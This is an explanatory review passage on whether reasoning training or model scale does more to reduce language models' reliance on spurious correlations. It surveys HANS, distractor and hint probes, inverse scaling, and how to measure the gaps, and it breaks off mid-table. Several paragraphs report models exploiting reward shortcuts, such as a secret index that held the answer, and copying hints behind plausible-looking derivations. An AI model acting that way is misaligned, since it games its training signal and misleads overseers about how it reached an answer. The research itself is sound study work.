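# Does reasoning training reduce language models' reliance on spurious correlations more than scale does?

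## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on one is measured

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in some body of data, even though the feature does not make the answer right. For example, the word "amazing" usually goes with praise in film reviews, but negative reviews can use it too. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from statistical patterns in text. Relying on a pattern that holds for most training examples lowers a model's error on them, even if the pattern is irrelevant to the task. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can do well on ordinary tests but fail on questions where the correlation doesn't hold.

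Developers might lessen this dependence by making a model larger, redesigning its architecture (the layout of its network), or training it to reason step by step before it answers. Published results on these changes are hard to compare, partly because the field has no unified metrics for this kind of failure, as Kumar and Mishra (2025) note in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*.

Statistics alone cannot show which correlations are spurious, so someone who knows the task has to decide. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines a spurious correlation between a label y and an attribute a as one where P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data, so that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Almost any word meets that condition for some label. *Competency Problems* (2021), the source of the "amazing" example, argues that the sentiment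 of a review lies in combinations of words, and that a competent reader would not judge it by one word alone. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) used a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing the feature would not change the label, and that a feature whose change would alter the label may not correlate with it at all.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation instead of the intended solution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it classified new pictures with the same layout easily but did no better than chance when the positions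 changed. A test set with the original layout could not have exposed the problem, because rules based on position and shape give the same answers on those pictures.

### Word overlap and entailment

The best-known case in language comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", it no longer entails the hypothesis, even though it still contains all the hypothesis's words.

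In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 sentence pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it in MNLI, a crowdsourced training set of 392,702 pairs. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about the word "not".

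They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from thirty templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer on pairs from half the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, were almost always right on pairs where the rule works. On pairs where it fails, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs in which the second sentence only swaps the subject and object of the first.

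Models may score low on HANS partly because it is hard. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of it to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%, well below the 92% that other researchers had measured for the same population on MNLI. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), whereas the models' errors were concentrated in one half. That imbalance, more than the low scores themselves, suggests that the models rely on a shortcut.

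When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, which suggests that their earlier failures were due more to the training data than to the networks' capacity. The result also shows a limit of the test, because a model trained on such pairs may have learned little more than the templates. HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent model may well have been trained on it. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data.

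### Where a cue can sit

A language model goes through several kinds of training, and each can introduce its own cues. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on selected inputs paired with the outputs developers want. Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model.

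In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, an automatic check of the final answer supplies a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each sampled answer against the others the model gave to the same question. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Reasoning training is any training after pretraining, by imitation or by reinforcement, that teaches a model to write useful intermediate steps. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. Users can switch it off on some of these models.

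Pretraining text contains unintended cues, such as familiar phrasings that usually precede a certain answer. In arithmetic, for example, Kumar and Mishra note that a model may use remembered rules of thumb or simple number patterns instead of a sound procedure. Fine-tuning data adds cues from its writers' habits. Ravuru and Srivastava report that the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Another such cue is word overlap, which is associated with "entailment".

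A cue can also be added to the prompt. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the words "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an answer, in front of maths and code questions. The model has not learned that sentence as part of a dataset's pattern, so if it follows the hint, it does so because of a general tendency to defer that it learned in earlier training.

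A spurious correlation is hardest to see when it is in the reward. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the automatic check accepted a maths answer if it was correct or divisible by 5. Inspecting the questions would not have revealed this. Reward models, which learn to score answers from human or machine preferences, have the same weakness. Ravuru and Srivastava's automated search found interpretable spurious correlations in the preference data of RewardBench2, a benchmark for such models.

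Reasoning training uses its own questions and reward, so it may weaken a dependence from pretraining while creating a new one. Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a new dependence by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on maths questions whose index number was secretly the answer. The model earned a higher reward than one trained on questions without this shortcut, but its performance collapsed when the index was missing or wrong.

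### The main probes

The usual probes all change a cue and check the model's response, but they differ in whether the answer should change. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates invariance tests, which alter something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip it. For example, adding a sentence about a neighbour's shoe size should leave the answer the same, while swapping the judge and the actor should change it. A model that answers "entailment" to everything would pass any invariance test, which is a good reason to run both kinds.

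HANS is a challenge set, a collection of cases chosen because a rule the model is suspected of using fails on them. Ravuru and Srivastava generalize this idea. They take real examples that contain the cue but whose correct label differs from the one that usually accompanies it, and test whether the model predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. They then use a second model to edit out the cue while keeping the meaning, and measure how much the predicted probability changes.

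The procedure distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. It found ten features in MNLI, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on six. In sentiment classification, it found correlated features but no reliance on them.

Planted cues give the experimenter more control, since the link is known from the start. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 maths problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. In one run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web index number. At test time, they put the tag on school maths problems. The share of search calls rose from 0.9% without the tag to 40.1% with it, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Measuring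 accuracy alone would have shown a gap of 1.4 points and missed the agent's strong learned dependence on the tag.

A distractor is irrelevant material added to a question. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and creates 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence inserted. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The inserted sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates its problems from symbolic graphs, which allows exact control over the amount of irrelevant material. Two other test sets, GSM-NoOp and Math500-Noop, also add distractors.

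Distractor tests measure susceptibility to irrelevant material, which is related to reliance on a learned correlation but distinct from it. The irrelevant sentence added to a problem need not have been correlated with any answer in training. A learned correlation is still one plausible explanation for the errors, because nearly every number matters in ordinary school problems and a model that uses all of them will usually be right. But a model may also just lose track in a longer text. Shi and colleagues found that added sentences lowered accuracy more when they were on the problem's topic or used names that overlapped with its characters' names, while the size of the inserted number made little difference. These results fit either explanation, so I would not count a drop in accuracy on a distractor test as proof of a shortcut without further evidence.

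The remaining common probe is an inserted hint. Zhang and colleagues count a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. The written reasoning often doesn't reveal the shortcut, since a model can take the answer from the hint and then produce a plausible derivation. They therefore also measured how early in the chain of thought the model's probabilities settled on an answer, and found that shortcut responses tended to settle early. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In its synthetic arithmetic tasks, models skipped steps more often when one number took certain values that correlated directly with the solution.

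### Absolute and relative gaps

The reliance gap is the fall in accuracy when an experimenter removes, reverses or adds a cue while the task still determines the right answer. For a distractor, let A be the accuracy without it and D the accuracy with it. The absolute gap is A − D, in percentage points. The relative gap is (A − D) / A, the share of the original accuracy that the model loses. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the relative form as the Performance Drop Rate because absolute drops may not be comparable between models with different baselines, and *Robustness Over Time* (2023) uses the same formula. Shi and colleagues report D / A, which is one minus the relative gap.

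The choice between the absolute and relative gap can change which model looks better. Suppose model P falls from 90% to 72% and model Q from 50% to 40%. Q does better by the absolute gap, losing 10 points against P's 18, but they tie by the relative gap because each loses a fifth of its accuracy. If Q falls to 38% instead, it still does better by the absolute gap, but P does better by the relative gap. This also happens in real results. Shi and colleagues tested one OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, under two prompts, one containing a worked example with its chain of thought and the other containing only the instruction to think step by step.

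| Case | Accuracy without distractor | Accuracy with distractor | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P (invented) | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% |
| Model Q (invented) | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 20% |
| Model Q, larger fall (invented) | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 24% |
| Shi and colleagues, worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 22.6 points | 24% |
| Shi and colleagues, instruction only | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 points | 34% |

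The absolute and relative gaps are both valid measures. The absolute gap shows how many more questions the model will get wrong, and the relative gap shows how much of its original accuracy it keeps. A study should report both accuracies so that readers can compute either gap.

Shi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every variant of it correctly. By that measure, the model solved 6% of the problems when given the prompt with the worked example. With another model, text-davinci-003, a prompt that breaks problems into smaller ones led to higher average accuracy than the worked example (76.3% versus 68.4%) but fewer problems solved by the stricter measure (5% versus 9%).

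A small gap is also uninformative when baseline accuracy is low, because a model that is nearly guessing on a four-option test has little accuracy left to lose. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) warns that even a rise in accuracy on reworded problems does not show robustness when the starting accuracy is low.

Ceiling effects are a worse problem for this question, because larger models and reasoning models both tend to score near the maximum. Suppose that adding a distractor to easy problems lowers a small model's accuracy from 98% to 88% and a large model's from 99% to 98%. The large model's smaller drop could mean that it has learned to ignore the distractor. It could also mean that the model finds these problems so easy that the distractor rarely causes an error, in which case harder problems would bring back the larger drop. A ceiling can also hide progress, because if the small model loses only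 one point, a better model has almost no room to improve.

When hints point to the right answer, the definition that Zhang and colleagues use limits a model's shortcut answers to questions it fails without a hint. A model that solves 60 of 100 questions unaided can therefore have at most 40 shortcut answers, and one that solves 97 can have at most three, even if it copies the hint every time. Hints that point to a wrong answer avoid this limit because following them lowers accuracy.

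In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on six datasets under 24 variations each, such as paraphrases, added random strings and changes in temperature (which controls how random the model's sampling is), and counted how often a model gave the same answer under all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this consistency. The researchers conclude that robustness may need less separate attention because it comes with competence. In a comparison of reasoning training with scale, whichever raises accuracy more will therefore probably also seem to reduce reliance on spurious correlations more.

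Accuracy does not fully predict consistency, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. None of these variations was a cue that favoured a wrong answer, so the results for a real shortcut might differ.

One partial remedy is to count only questions that both models answer correctly without the cue. This requires several samples per question. A model that gets a question right half the time by luck may get it wrong on the next attempt even if the prompt is unchanged, and that error could be mistaken for an effect of the cue.

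### What "more than scale" has to mean

Scale here means a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, together with the pretraining compute that goes with it. The length of thinking is a separate quantity. The claim that reasoning training reduces reliance more than scale does is then a claim about two differences on the same probe:

- the gap of a base model minus the gap of that same model after reasoning training;
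- the gap of that base model minus the gap of a larger model from the same training recipe.

Reasoning training wins if the drop in the gap that it brings is the bigger of the two.

Many published comparisons do not have this form. *None of the Others* (2025) tested a mixed collection of models on multiple-choice questions altered to prevent them from relying on memorised answers. The average drop in accuracy was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a medium-sized reasoning model, had the smallest drop, while some of the large models had large ones. But the models also differed in developer, release year and training data, and newer models generally did better, so the result does not establish whether reasoning training or one of these other differences was responsible.

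Model size has to vary within one recipe for the same reason. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in maths problems across several languages. The relative drop in performance grew with size in Google's Gemma-3 family and shrank with size in the GPT-OSS family. Researchers who tested only Gemma-3 would have reached the opposite conclusion from those who tested only GPT-OSS. The Gemma-3 pattern closely resembles inverse scaling, in which performance falls as size or another stated quantity rises. Comparing models by parameter count also requires care, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them.

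Even with a clean design, whether reasoning training reduces the gap more than scale does depends on how much larger the larger model is. In an invented example, a base model with 8 billion parameters has a gap of 20 points, which reasoning training cuts to 13. Under the same recipe as the base model, a 16-billion model has a gap of 17 and an 80-billion model a gap of 11. Reasoning training therefore reduces the gap by seven points, which is more than the three from doubling the size but less than the nine from a tenfold increase. The data can't settle which size ratio to use, but one principled way to choose is to match the compute needed to run the models. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters in a dense model, so a reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens uses about as much compute as a model ten times its size that answers briefly.

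The thinking budget, the number of tokens a model may use before it answers, is also left open. Suppose the 13-point gap was measured with a budget of 4,000 tokens, and a budget of 500 tokens gave a gap of 18 points. With the smaller budget, reasoning training would reduce the gap by only two points, less than doubling the model's size would. More thinking could also widen the gap.

The compute budget should also count repeated sampling. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per question and took the majority, accuracy with distractors under the worked-example prompt rose from 72.4% to 88.1%, with no training and no extra parameters. Adding a sentence telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%. If only one of the models being compared gets such help, the comparison measures the effect of the help.

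The base model should therefore have the same prompt and the same room to write out its steps. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of reasoning training with the effect of writing out steps. A reasoning model with its thinking mode switched off can't stand in for the base model, because the training has still changed its weights. The strictest control would fine-tune the base model on the same questions with only their final answers, because new examples can stop a model from relying on a shortcut even when they contain no reasoning, as the retraining on HANS-like pairs showed.

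## What larger models do with shortcuts

A larger model might depend less on shortcuts because it can learn more of the task. In natural language inference, a network that represents sentence structure poorly can use little besides word overlap to predict the label. A network that represents it well can also use who did what to whom, which predicts the label correctly even for the rare training pairs where word overlap fails. A few such pairs may be enough for a capable model to learn the intended solution, while a weaker model can only memorize them or get them wrong.

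The same abilities could also increase dependence on shortcuts. A larger model can detect weaker regularities, including ones that nobody intended, and it memorizes more of its pretraining text. It is also better at inferring a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, even if the pattern is an accident of the user's choice of examples. If no example contradicts a cue, the cue and the intended rule fit the data equally well, so extra capacity does not by itself favor the intended rule.

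### Early results on fine-tuned models

The first evidence mostly favored larger models. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where the overlap rule fails on half the pairs. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and its large version has 340 million. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was trained on ten times as much text. They repeated the experiment with QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora that a model has to label as paraphrases or not, and tested the models on PAWS. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which use the same words but differ in meaning.

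| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, BERT large beat BERT base by 8.9 points, and RoBERTa large beat RoBERTa base by 3.0. More pretraining text helped at least as much, since RoBERTa base scored 11.6 points above BERT base. Fine-tuning for more passes through the data also helped. McCoy and colleagues had measured 53.8% for BERT base, and Tu and colleagues got 62.5% from the same model, largely by fine-tuning it longer. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. On PAWS, however, neither size nor pretraining made much difference, and every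 model scored below 50%.

To find out where the HANS gains came from, the researchers removed the counterexamples from the training data. They counted 727 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule and deleted these first, then others with slightly less overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell to near chance for most of the pretrained models, though RoBERTa large did slightly better than the rest. Deleting the same number of random pairs did no harm. The larger models were therefore learning more from the few examples that contradicted the overlap rule, rather than discovering by themselves that the rule is bad.

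This also helps explain the poor results on PAWS. QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on the challenge sets, all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with 11,990 training pairs. Models seem to need more counterexamples when the intended solution is harder to learn.

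Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found no such benefit from size. They trained models on one source of text and tested them on another. BERT base lost 4.4 points and BERT large 5.3 when trained on short reviews by film critics and tested on long reviews by the public. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, the base model lost 17.1 points and the large one 24.7 in going from headlines to other news text. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text, usually lost less than either.

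These shifts change vocabulary, style and subject at once, so a drop may reflect unfamiliar text more than a particular shortcut. The comparison between model sizes also depends on how the drop is measured. In a reading test that moved from CNN to Daily Mail articles, BERT large lost more points than BERT base (7.4 against 6.6) but a smaller share of its original score (11% against 12%). The results of Hendrycks and colleagues are good evidence that size doesn't bring general robustness, but weak evidence about reliance on any one cue.

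### Cues planted in the prompt

Newer models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with four labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. To test for shortcuts, they gave every example with one of the labels the same trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added that trigger to test texts with the opposite label and measured the fall in accuracy. As a control, they kept the trigger in the prompt but left the test texts clean. This changed accuracy by less than five points in nearly every case, so the trigger had not simply made the examples less useful.

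The tests covered two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four sizes of Meta's OPT. With the word as the trigger, GPT-2 base lost an average of 1.0 point over three review datasets, while GPT-2 large lost 33.7. But GPT-2 base was right only about half the time on clean reviews, so it had not learned the task from the prompt, and its small loss means that it usually missed the cue as well.

The OPT models are a fairer test because all of them could do the task. Averaged over four datasets, clean accuracy rose from 84% at 1.3 billion parameters to 90% at 13 billion. The word trigger lowered accuracy by an average of 8.8 points at 1.3 billion, 5.4 at 2.7 billion, 9.4 at 6.7 billion and 18.9 at 13 billion. The sentence trigger lowered it by 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points at the same sizes. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models exploit shortcuts more. Their results support this for the largest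 OPT model and the word trigger, which is the subtler of the two, but the sentence trigger lowered accuracy by about the same amount at every size. On product reviews, the 13-billion model lost the least accuracy to the sentence trigger.

They report the same trend for information extraction, but the OPT scores mostly show the opposite. In one task, the model had to pick out a director's name from a question about a film, and the cue was a marker on both sides of the name. At test time, the marker surrounded an actor's name instead. When the marker was a word, the score fell by 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 for the largest. One plausible reason is that the question asks for a director, so a capable model can tell that the marked name is wrong.

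### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022, researchers ran a contest with prize money for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners out of 99 submissions. The researchers tested the winning tasks on several model families whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, and they hired people to check that the answers marked as correct were right. The contest selected for such tasks, so it can show that they exist but not how common they are.

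One winner, Hindsight Neglect, is a clear case of a spurious correlation in a prompt. The model reads ten examples of someone taking a bet, each with an answer to whether that was the right decision, and must then judge a final bet. In all ten examples, good bets happen to win and bad bets lose, so the outcome predicts the answer. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. The expected value is 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70, so the bet is bad, but David wins. The smallest models scored near chance, while larger ones picked up the link between winning and "yes" and scored below chance.

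In other winning tasks, the misleading pattern comes from pretraining. In Memo Trap, the model must give a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models are more likely to choose "fonder". In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462 and the model must give its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models give more weight to what they learned in pretraining and less to the prompt. They cite an earlier finding that models memorize roughly 19% more of their training data with each tenfold increase in size.

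The trend didn't always continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four and improved throughout on one. The researchers suggest, though they didn't test this, that each task contains an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models would be unable to do either task, medium-sized models would do only the easier one, and the largest would ignore the easier task and do the real one.

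| Task | Source of the wrong answer | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Pattern in the prompt's examples | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Answers repeated from the prompt's examples | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |
| Memo Trap | Memorized quotation | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Redefine | Usual meaning of a symbol or word | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

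Performance can turn upward at the largest scale without returning to the smallest model's level, though. The largest PaLM model did better than the smallest on only three of the 11 tasks. McKenzie and colleagues make this objection about Memo Trap and two other tasks that Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped. Comparing with the smallest model can also mislead. On a logic task called Modus Tollens, the 1B model scored 100%, but the right answer to every question is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would get the same score.

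Results on the four tasks in the table suggest that size helps models resist patterns in the prompt more than patterns learned in pretraining. The results of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, are consistent with this. It did well on Hindsight Neglect and almost perfectly on Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and its training differed in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of scale.

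PaLM did worst on Hindsight Neglect at 8 billion parameters and improved at larger sizes. Tang and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, so they may have seen only the decline in performance that comes before a similar improvement.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found that larger models still depend heavily on shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a subtle cue, the order of parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 invented examples about facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact always had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". At test time, they asked for some facts in another kind's pattern.

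With the exact wording from training, a wrong pattern lowered the 1B model's score from 0.93 to 0.42, the 7B model's from 0.92 to 0.51 and the 13B model's from 0.94 to 0.40. These drops of 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 show no steady trend with model size. Another test replaced key words with antonyms but kept the sentence pattern. The models still scored at least 0.90 when the pattern matched the kind of fact, even though the sentence now meant something else.

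The test is harsh because Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote vague sentences that say only that X and Y are related, so the pattern may be the best clue a model has to which relation the question is about. The fine-tuning data also contained no counterexamples to the link between pattern and relation, so it is not surprising that a larger model does no better. The result agrees with what Tu and colleagues found when they removed the counterexamples from MNLI.

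When Shaib and colleagues reworded the questions, the 1B model's score fell from 0.53 to 0.44 and the 13B model's from 0.84 to 0.50. The larger model scored higher on both versions but dropped further. *PHRBENCH* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger study, which covers 18 models and samples ten responses to each prompt. It takes 460 questions from chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming and adds to each either a true passage or one that contains a falsehood, such as a misreported condition or a broken scientific rule. Neither passage gives away the answer.

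| Models | Score without misleading material | Score with it | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B, reworded questions | 53% | 44% | 9 points | 17% |
| OLMo-2 13B, reworded questions | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 points | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 points | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 points | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 points | 19% |
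| Llama-3.1 8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 points | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 points | 15% |

Between its smallest and largest versions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gained 27.6 points of accuracy with true passages, while the accuracy it lost from false ones doubled. Despite this larger loss, the largest version is still the better choice for correct answers, because it is right more than twice as often as the smallest when given the false passage. McKenzie and colleagues mention a similar, older case involving OpenAI's programming model Codex. When prompts contained subtle bugs, larger versions wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but they also fell further behind their own performance on clean prompts.

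A growing gap does not prove that a model has become easier to mislead. Suppose that the false passage makes a model lose a share r of the questions it would have got right, and makes it answer correctly, by luck, a share g of those it would have got wrong. If A is its accuracy without the passage, the absolute gap is

rA − g(1 − A).

The gap grows with A even if r and g stay the same. Suppose a model loses r = 25% of the questions it would otherwise get right and gains g = 5% of those it would otherwise get wrong. Out of 100 questions, a model that would get 20 right loses five and gains four, for a gap of one point. A model that would get 60 right loses 15 and gains two, for a gap of 13 points. The relative gap also rises, from 5% to about 22%, although the two models are equally easy to mislead on any given question.

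In Qwen2.5, the relative gap is almost constant, so the gap in points doubles mostly because the larger model started with more right answers. That explanation doesn't work well for Qwen3. For r and g to be the same at 8 and 235 billion parameters, the false passage would have to correct about 30% of the wrong answers, which seems implausible. The larger Qwen3 model is probably easier to mislead on these questions, although it is also a mixture of experts, so it differs from the smaller one in more than size.

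The baseline in *PHRBENCH* also complicates the comparison, because it is a question with a true passage, not a question by itself. If larger models make better use of the true passage, their gap will be wider even if the falsehood harms them no more than it harms smaller models. Larger models also challenged the falsehood more often. The share of responses that identified and corrected it rose from 7.6% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 26.5% in the largest, and from 25.6% to 39.1% in Qwen3. A correction did not always lead to the right answer, and in 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the falsehood and answered the question correctly.

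Inverse scaling also occurs in ordinary tests without planted cues. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark questions on which larger versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral did worse than smaller ones. These made up 3.9% to 11.3% of the questions in each benchmark. On them, smaller Llama models scored 48% to 68% and larger ones 41% to 54%. Some of the difference is probably chance, since the researchers chose the questions for this pattern. The low shares suggest that size usually helps, or at least does no harm. The benchmarks DistractionIF and Shortcut Suite also compare models of different sizes, but they vary reasoning at the same time.

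### What decides the direction

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, that increasing model size does not fix shortcut learning and often makes it worse. That conclusion is too sweeping, given the results on HANS and Hindsight Neglect, but the survey usefully distinguishes shortcuts that are preferences from a model's training from those that are patterns it picks up from the examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at learning a new link between inputs and labels from such examples, and Song and colleagues suggest this is one reason they also learn spurious links more readily.

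The effect of model size therefore depends on where the cue is. If it is in the fine-tuning data, a larger model can learn to ignore it, provided that the data include exceptions and the model can learn the intended solution from them. If it is in the prompt, a model must be large enough to detect it before relying on it, so reliance tends to rise with size among smaller models. Reliance may fall again once models are large enough to solve the real task. If the cue was memorized in pretraining, a larger model has usually memorized it more firmly, which makes it harder for the instruction in the prompt to override.

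Evidence against the cue can change the result even in this last case. Wei and colleagues repeated Redefine with one solved example in the prompt, which showed the model that it should use the new meaning. The 540-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1% to 69.1%, while the 1-billion model fell from 71.5% to 64.8%. Accuracy had declined steadily with size, but with the example it was nearly flat. A single example wasn't always enough. On a task that asks the model to break a repeating pattern, the largest model rose from 0.1% to 24.4% when the example varied from question to question, but only to 0.2% when every question had the same example. On a third task, choosing the more informative of two facts, an example raised the 540-billion model's accuracy by 11 points and lowered the 62-billion model's by 12.

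This complicates any comparison between scale and reasoning training. Scale tends to look bad when an experimenter plants a cue in a prompt that contains nothing to contradict it, especially if the models are small. The same increase in size can appear to reduce reliance on the cue if the cue is in a training set with a few hundred clear exceptions.

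## What architecture and the training objective change

To isolate the effect of architecture on shortcut use, researchers would have to train different architectures of the same size on the same data, which few studies do. Released models with different architectures usually also differ in size, training text and fine-tuning. Training text alone can matter a lot, as the gap between BERT and RoBERTa on HANS showed.

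The controlled comparisons below use small models and artificial problems, and they provide more evidence about the training objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) than about architecture. They do not cover attention variants such as the Differential Transformer, which is designed to reduce attention to irrelevant text.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Many systems fetch documents and put them in the prompt for a model to use in its answer. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed such documents without changing their meaning. They simplified or complicated the style, had a language model paraphrase the text, reordered the sentences, converted the text to formats such as JSON, or added a date or web address. For rewritten texts, another language model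 checked that the old and new versions entailed each other.

Their main measure is the robustness rate, the share of cases in which a right answer stays right or a wrong one stays wrong. Unlike the reliance gap, it also counts improvements as a lack of robustness. On questions that Mistral-7B could answer from memory, with documents that contained the answer, paraphrasing turned 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 6.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy barely moved, although about one answer in eight changed. A model can also score well by being wrong both times. When Mistral-7B didn't know the answer and the document lacked it, the rate was above 98% for every change.

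The researchers then compared large models on SIG_Wiki, a smaller set of difficult cases.

| Robustness rate on SIG_Wiki | Style | Source | Sentence order | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (dense) | 78.5% | 76.0% | 88.6% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 96.5% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (V3's reasoning counterpart) | 84.5% | 87.3% | 83.3% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
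| Llama-3.1-8B (dense) | 10.0% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 96.5% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

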